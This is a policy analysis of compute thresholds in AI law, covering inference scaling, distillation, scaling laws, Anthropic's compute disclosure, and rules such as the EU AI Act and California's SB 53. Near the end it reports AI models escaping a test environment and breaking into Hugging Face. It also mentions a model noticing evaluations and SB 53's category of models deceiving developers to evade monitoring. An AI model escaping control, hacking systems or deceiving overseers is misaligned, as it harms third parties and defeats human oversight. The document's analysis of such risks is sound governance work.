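AISI tested how a larger token budget and a newer model each affected performance in a simulated attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The newer model benefited from better methods as well as more compute, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of training compute alone. Still, extra inference improved performance much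 less than using a better model did, and the better models usually gained the most from it.

### Can a small model perform like a much larger one?

Ord argues that inference scaling could undermine training thresholds in two ways. First, an operator could run a finished model with enough inference to make it perform like one from a higher class. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

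The example replaces three orders of magnitude of training compute with four of inference compute. That rate, about 1.3 orders of inference for each order of training, is reasonable and close to what Jones and Ruiloba Portilla found. But it is doubtful that the trade can continue for three orders of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expected a single technique to save about one order, and combinations of techniques to save two or three. They expected larger savings only for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

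Ord accepts that current methods reach plateaus, but notes that developers keep finding ways to delay them. For example, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla similarly finds that newer models improve for longer before reaching a plateau.

Someone could afford to do this for a few tasks. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters, and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand times as much is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $20 at Grok 4's price per operation, or several times that if the chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. But about 55 million such answers would take as much compute as the 10²⁷ FLOP training run, so a company with millions of customers would do better to train the larger model.

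This makes Ord's first argument strongest for criminals or spies with a small number of valuable tasks. Ord's example is someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon. Hacking fits the evidence better, because a program can immediately check whether an attack worked. Checking a recipe for a pathogen takes laboratory work, and more attempts help little if the person can't tell which one is right.

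Some writers go further than Ord. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Caparelli Piochi's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a model below the EU's threshold could match a leading one, but not that inference replaced training, since o1 also relied on long reasoning and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute its training took.

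Models above a threshold can use extra inference too, and the gpt-oss comparison suggests that they often use it better. The threshold will therefore still pick out most of the strongest systems. But a regulator assessing a model just below the threshold should allow for extra inference improving its capabilities as much as at least ten times more training compute would, and by more for tasks such as hacking.

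### Can expensive answers train the next model?

Ord's second argument is that inference can produce training data. A developer runs a model with far more inference than customers would pay for, then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra inference. The developer then gives the new model extra inference and repeats the process, which is known as iterated distillation and amplification.

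AlphaGo Zero learned this way, with search providing the better moves. By Ord's count, it went through about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Every game of Go has a clear winner, so the program always got feedback on whether it had played well. Developers can get similar feedback in mathematics and programming, but not in most other work. Ord also warns that the gains may run out after a few rounds or that each round may need a larger model. In October 2025, Ord saw no sign that any company had made the full cycle work for language models.

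Ruiloba Portilla considers this argument harder to dismiss than the first, although the evidence is indirect. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes it much cheaper to produce good training examples. That estimate is fragile, since a weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 without the results for one score level. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

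Even the lower figure is a fast fall in price. Distillation is one cause, but Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheaper model may therefore be less capable than a more expensive one with the same score.

Whether a threshold would cover such training depends on which compute the rule counts. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 100 tokens of reasoning and rejected attempts for each token of training data that its developer keeps. Producing a trillion tokens of kept data would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, but 30 billion, enough for a good deal of post-training, would take only 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

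The European Commission counts this compute if the data is private, but it exempts the training of the teacher model. A developer could start a new count each round by training a new model from scratch. After ten rounds, the total for the last model would include its own training and the data made for it, but not the nine earlier rounds that improved its teacher. If the developer kept training the same model instead, every round would count. The second argument is therefore a serious problem for thresholds, but a regulator could reduce it by changing the accounting rules.

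### Proposals to regulate inference

Ansari found that none of the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging code of practice covers inference. According to Ord, however, the EU code of practice that accompanies the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account.

Ord suggests lowering the threshold for models built to use a lot of inference. A rule could cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, as well as those above about 10²⁴ FLOP whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. Ord concedes that this would make the threshold less clear. Training models to reason has become common, so the lower figure might become the effective threshold for most developers, and a run of that size costs only about $1 million.

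*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring compute as a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. If 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace one order of magnitude of training compute, training would get 1.2 times the weight of inference. But this measure keeps rising with extra inference even after performance has levelled off. It also has no fixed value for a model, because users can choose how much inference to use after release.

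Caparelli Piochi would keep the threshold unchanged but also require developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. These duties need no scientific breakthrough, but a limit on one call is a poor guide to what a user can do with thousands of calls. Records of reasoning are useful only if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer, and Caparelli Piochi treats this as an open problem.

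Testing at large budgets is the most useful of the three, and AISI already does it, but it is expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate on hacking tasks, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. AISI is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

None of this applies to people who download a model's parameters and run it themselves. The developer of an open model can state what it tested, but can't limit how much inference others use or see what they use it for. Distillation causes a similar problem, since a small student model may have learned from answers that took another model a lot of inference to produce, and may need little inference itself.

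Cloud companies could check the identities of inference customers, as some proposals already ask them to do for large training runs. Ansari explains that this is harder because inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many sent by software, while a training customer is usually a large organisation with one long job. A user can also spread requests over many accounts, and examining individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than recording the size of a training run.

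Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 of them use technology already in commercial use. The methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None was adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model.

A companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), raises a further difficulty for rules that treat training and inference differently. Monitors can currently distinguish the two by their patterns of chip use, but those patterns may become more alike. In reinforcement learning, chips already spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers.

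## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Two models with the same training compute can perform differently because their users allow them different amounts of inference compute, or because one developer had better data or methods. A rule based on training compute works only if these differences are small compared with the effect of training compute.

### What a scaling law predicts

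Scaling laws predict loss, the error a model makes in guessing the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these token losses over a long test text.

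Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the loss for any combination of model size and training data. If the developer always chooses the best combination for its budget, the formula reduces to

L = E + k/C^γ

where C is the training compute, E is the error that no model can remove, and k is a constant. The exponent γ equals αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which makes γ about 0.15. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 30% of the error above E, and halving that error takes about 90 times as much compute.

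For Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.86, and a perfect model's loss would be 1.69, the value of E. At these three losses, the typical probability a model assigns to the right token is 14%, 16% and 18%, respectively.

These small changes are averages over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with hacking or biology. The formula can't show whether a model has become slightly better at everything or much better at one dangerous thing. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

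A scaling law also describes only one way of training. If a developer filters its data better or changes the model's design, the curve changes, and the old one no longer shows how much compute is needed to reach a given loss.

### Same loss, different abilities

Loss describes a model at the end of pre-training. It doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's losses on 4 December 2026, together with scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists figures for both companies' models.

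| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' losses can't be compared, because the figure depends on the test text and on how text is divided into tokens. Within OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the first four but came third in capability. o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training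 and the shift to reasoning models.

Most rules count post-training towards training compute, but Epoch AI argues that a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds far more ability than a FLOP of pre-training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 at its highest reasoning effort scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Reasoning training probably increased training compute by less than a tenth, and Epoch AI thinks that using that much compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

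The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the training, because o1 also used much more inference to answer each question. But users can get that benefit only from a model that can reason at length, which models learn to do through reasoning training. The trend across companies also suggests that this training improves capabilities. After the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI found a rise of 6 points a year among models without such training.

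High returns on a small amount of reinforcement learning don't guarantee high returns on a large amount. The small amount may have been so effective because it brought out abilities that pre-training had already created. Epoch AI says reasoning training works only with a strong pre-trained model. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, the difference in value between a FLOP of reinforcement learning and a FLOP of pre-training could shrink.

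Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, using 3% of that model's training compute. Tools can also make a model more capable without additional training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes the same Claude model a much better programmer by giving it access to files and other software.

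### Compute and test scores across 809 models

The comparisons so far involve a few famous models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's training compute, calculated as 6ND, to its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Their equation has the form

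ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀C + period + company + remainder

where y is the score. "Period" captures improvements in method that the whole field shared, "company" captures the lasting advantages of one developer, and the remainder is whatever is particular to the model.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. According to the equation, ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%.

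Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. Between 32% and 47% of the variation, depending on the sample, was specific to individual models. Even among models from the same company and period, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. An efficient model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10²⁶. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the difference in efficiency was 186-fold.

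Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered much more for the best models. It accounted for 77% of the top model's predicted score in the first of their three periods and 88% in the last. These percentages are shares of a single model's predicted score, so they don't measure the same thing as the 32%. Compute's share is high mainly because the top models' compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method were worth only a factor of 7.5.

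That result supports the idea that a developer needs enormous compute to lead, but it is sensitive to when the data end. The last model to take the top spot in the data was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained without large-scale reasoning training. A few weeks after the data end, OpenAI released o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capability index despite its weaker pre-training. If the data had run a few months longer, the best model's performance would probably have depended less on compute.

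### How fast do training methods improve?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach a certain loss or test score and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f. A developer that adopts the new method gets the same result as one that uses f times as much compute with the old method. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by f.

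Researchers estimate f in two main ways. The first is to collect models from many years and measure how much the compute needed for a given result fell. The second is to train small models with one improvement removed at a time and measure how much more compute they need to reach the same result.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so the compute needed for a given loss halved roughly every nine months. The 22,000-fold estimate became the standard figure, but in 2025 Whitfill argued that it could be about ten times too high. Developers with more compute also tended to use better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

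| Estimate | What had to stay equal | Period | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Accuracy at recognising images | 2012–2019 | 44 times | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000 times | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | Loss of language models | 2012–2023 | About 2,200 times | 2.0 times |
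| Mertens and colleagues (2026), shared progress only | Score on MMLU-Pro | Early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 times | About 3.5 times |

The last estimate counts only methods that spread across the whole field. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, 15% after adjusting for lucky guesses. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, but one unusual model out of hundreds set that record, so it is a poor guide to what a typical developer can do.

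### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the factor of 22,000 by the second method, removing well-known improvements from a small transformer and retraining it. Most of the improvements contributed less than a factor of two each. Combined with the earlier change from recurrent LSTM models to transformers, the improvements would have multiplied to a gain of 21.7 if their effects were independent, but the measured gain was 7.9. Even after adding estimates from other work for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for less than a factor of 100.

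They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. At a fairly easy target loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a harder one, it needed 29 times less. The gain grew with scale because the transformer's loss also falls faster as compute increases. If the error above the floor falls as 1/C^a with the old method and 1/C^b with the new one, the compute-equivalent gain is

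f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute, even if nobody invents anything else. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 compute levels and got a total gain of 3,360 times. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data.

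Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from developers buying more chips and using a few old ideas at larger scales. The rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Methods seem to improve every year as budgets grow when compared with an LSTM, but they may hardly improve when compared with a transformer from a few years ago.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The experiments also looked mainly at architecture, and provide little evidence about better data or reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many improvements depend on scale but doubts that this greatly distorts the figures AI companies use themselves. Davidson guesses that companies compare new methods with recent ones every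 few months, and a company's compute doesn't grow much in that time.

If this finding held generally, developers below a compute threshold would gain less from new methods than those above it, which would be reassuring for compute rules. But Mertens and colleagues found the largest falls in required compute among small models. The two results may both be right, because Gundlach and colleagues trained each model from scratch and measured its loss, while Mertens and colleagues measured test scores of models that may have learned from a stronger teacher model. A small developer can gain a lot from distillation even if it gains little from a new architecture, but someone else must have trained the teacher first.

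### Did progress speed up in 2026?

The evaluation group METR examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that growth in scores on the capability index hadn't sped up as much.

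The change may have been partly a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's figures give this some support, because its rate of improvement changed much less than OpenAI's. Its models' loss fell by 0.063 in the three years to April 2026 and, if an unreleased model is included, by another 0.025 in the next seven months, which is about twice the earlier rate.

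The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's test set is small and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Because OpenAI plotted loss against time, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger runs. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

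### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Scaling laws predict loss, but a legal threshold assumes knowledge of the scale at which dangerous abilities appear. Better data, fine-tuning and tools can all improve a model with little extra compute. Hooker also pointed to small models that beat much larger ones from a year or so before, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. Few models met the legal thresholds at the time, so Hooker saw the thresholds as precautions against future systems, set at levels supported by little evidence.

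Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the gap in training compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula 6ND, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴, or about five times as much. A fivefold difference in less than a year is still enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable.

Hooker's doubt about risk, as distinct from ability, is harder to answer. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, but it may be less likely to misbehave on its own. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan published the results of automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four Claude models that went into post-training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score, 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best, 2.67. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if risk simply rose with compute,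 but it is weak evidence of better behaviour, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

A 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown on how AI capabilities spread answers the argument from efficiency by distinguishing two effects of better methods. More developers can reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and every developer gets more from the compute it already has (the performance effect). If methods become ten times more efficient, a small developer with 10²⁴ FLOP can do what used to take 10²⁵, while a large one with 10²⁶ FLOP can do what used to take 10²⁷. The developers with the most compute should therefore still tend to reach new abilities first. Epoch AI also expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing where spending on compute is highest.

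This reply works best when every developer has the same methods. Mertens and colleagues estimated that some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others, mostly with small models. A company that keeps a method to itself can overtake a rival that has several times as much compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people often overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many took considerably less. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the post by the Chinese news site IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that compute had predicted the pace of progress less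 well than people expected.

In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surprisingly, most of Anthropic's models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP nearly two years later.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't explain how Anthropic counts. DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to check its total, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Claude. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification on X that the figure includes post-training, but it's still unclear whether it includes the compute for synthetic data or for a larger teacher model. If not, a Claude model's total could be below 10²⁶ FLOP partly because it learned from a model whose total was above that.

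"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov discusses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and expects Anthropic's next large run, planned for January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, informal estimates of more than 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 are too high for Anthropic's models.

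The disclosure is less surprising given the trend in training methods. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If better methods reduce the compute needed 3.5-fold a year, as Mertens and colleagues' figures imply, a developer could have matched Grok 4 with about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later and with just under 10²⁶ by November 2026. A Claude model that pushed the frontier in 2026 had to outperform Grok 4, so Anthropic was probably ahead of this trend, but nobody can work out how far ahead without the compute totals.

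Pilz, Heim and Brown's reply still holds if "the most compute" means a company's whole supply. Anthropic spends most of its compute on research, and at 35% utilisation its million or so H100 equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days. The company has enough compute to run thousands of experiments for every model it releases, and its better methods come from those experiments. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心.

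The reply is much weaker if it refers to the size of single training runs, which most laws measure. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. A fixed ceiling on training would lose its effect in the same way. A rival with 10,000 H100s, a hundredth of Anthropic's supply, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 11 months. It would still lack the results of Anthropic's experiments, but if someone published or stole them, it could get them without buying more chips.

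## Which laws use compute thresholds, and what do they require?

McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If so, most of them are not "frontier models" under California's SB 53. The European Union would presume that any of them trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions | Main duties |
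|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | 10²³, as a guide | Generates text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025 | 10²⁵ | Developer can contest the presumption | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | Reports to the federal government |
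| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut down, audits |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports |
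| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Advanced methods and serious potential effects | Risk management, reports to the science ministry |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | 10²⁵ | Over $100 million a year on frontier research for the strictest duties | Risk assessment, resident evaluators, faster incident reports |

All of these rules use compute to determine what they cover, and none forbids a training run because of its size. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds only the EU's lower threshold. Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, also exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the one proposed in AB 1. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, exceeds every figure in the table.

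### The European Union

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act sets no compute threshold for the lower level, so the Commission gave one in its 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only a guide, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech or play chess doesn't count, because it can't do much else.

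Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The stricter level applies to models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, the Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such abilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total training compute before starting a large pre-training run.

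Along with the notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception, for example by showing that it scores well below the leading models on benchmarks. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Because the standard for comparison is the most advanced models, the argument should get easier to make each year for a model trained with a given amount of compute. A model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been among the leaders in 2023, but it probably wouldn't be in 2026 unless its developer had unusually good methods.

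The Commission can also put a model below the 10²⁵ threshold in the stricter group, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

A developer in the stricter group must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

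Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Companies often don't know the original figure, in which case they can use a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. The new provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes. For a model with systemic risk, it also takes on the stricter duties.

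The European Commission set the 10²³ figure in its own guidelines and can revise it there. The 10²⁵ figure is in the Act, so changing it takes a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block within a few months. The Commission had not changed the figure this way when it published its guidelines in July 2025. New guidance can still change what developers have to count towards the 10²⁵ threshold, which for some models has much the same effect as changing the threshold itself.

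### South Korea and other countries

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change the number without going back to parliament. The decree sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP. To qualify, a model must also use the most advanced techniques and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights.

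Developers of such models have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for dealing with accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

Many AI laws don't use a compute threshold. Japan's 2025 law on AI doesn't have one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, however much compute the developer used to train the model.

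### The federal government's short-lived threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made 10²⁶ operations the standard American threshold. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from companies, to require reports from any company training a model above the threshold. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model's parameters, and the model's safety test results. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

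The order used 10²⁶ as a provisional threshold and required the Commerce Department to set and regularly update the definition. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued another federal rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would have required export licences for the unpublished parameters of models trained with at least that much compute. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies were due to start complying.

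### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had already copied the 10²⁶ figure into SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill would have let a state agency change the compute figure from 2027.

SB 1047 would have covered more of the supply chain than most later laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill placed duties on developers, auditors, and companies that rent out computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones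 that were just as dangerous.

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its purpose as gathering evidence for later laws. Because AI companies hold much of the technical knowledge, SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards, but they must disclose those safeguards, and state bodies can check the disclosures.

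SB 53 defines two groups of developers. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It must publish basic information about each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also forbids punishing employees who report serious dangers.

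Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft, and control their own use of their models. According to the National Law Review, they have to review the framework at least once a year, publish any material change within 30 days, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

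The bill's supporters narrowed the bill to answer objections, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation.

That last change makes the threshold slow to update. The Governor of California (2025) announced that the state's Department of Technology would recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department's first report is due in 2027. If the recent trend continues, the leading developers' training compute will have grown several times over between the law's passage and that report.

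When SB 53 passed, few models exceeded its threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cited outside estimates that these included recent models from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or talk out of their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

SB 53 can also cover a company without covering all its models. One model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and the company's revenue puts it in the group with the strictest duties. But Anthropic has to publish the information SB 53 requires about a new model, and report incidents involving it, only if that model is above the threshold.

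### SB 53 and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, although many people had assumed SB 53 would bring such events to the state's attention. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

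Accounts differ on whether SB 53 applied to the incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold. Constantin, citing Politico, also writes that it fell outside the existing rules. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2026), in *ASSURE Act*, calls it "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents had to be reported.

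"Threshold" in these accounts could easily be taken to mean 10²⁶ FLOP, but SB 53 also has a threshold for harm. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
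- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

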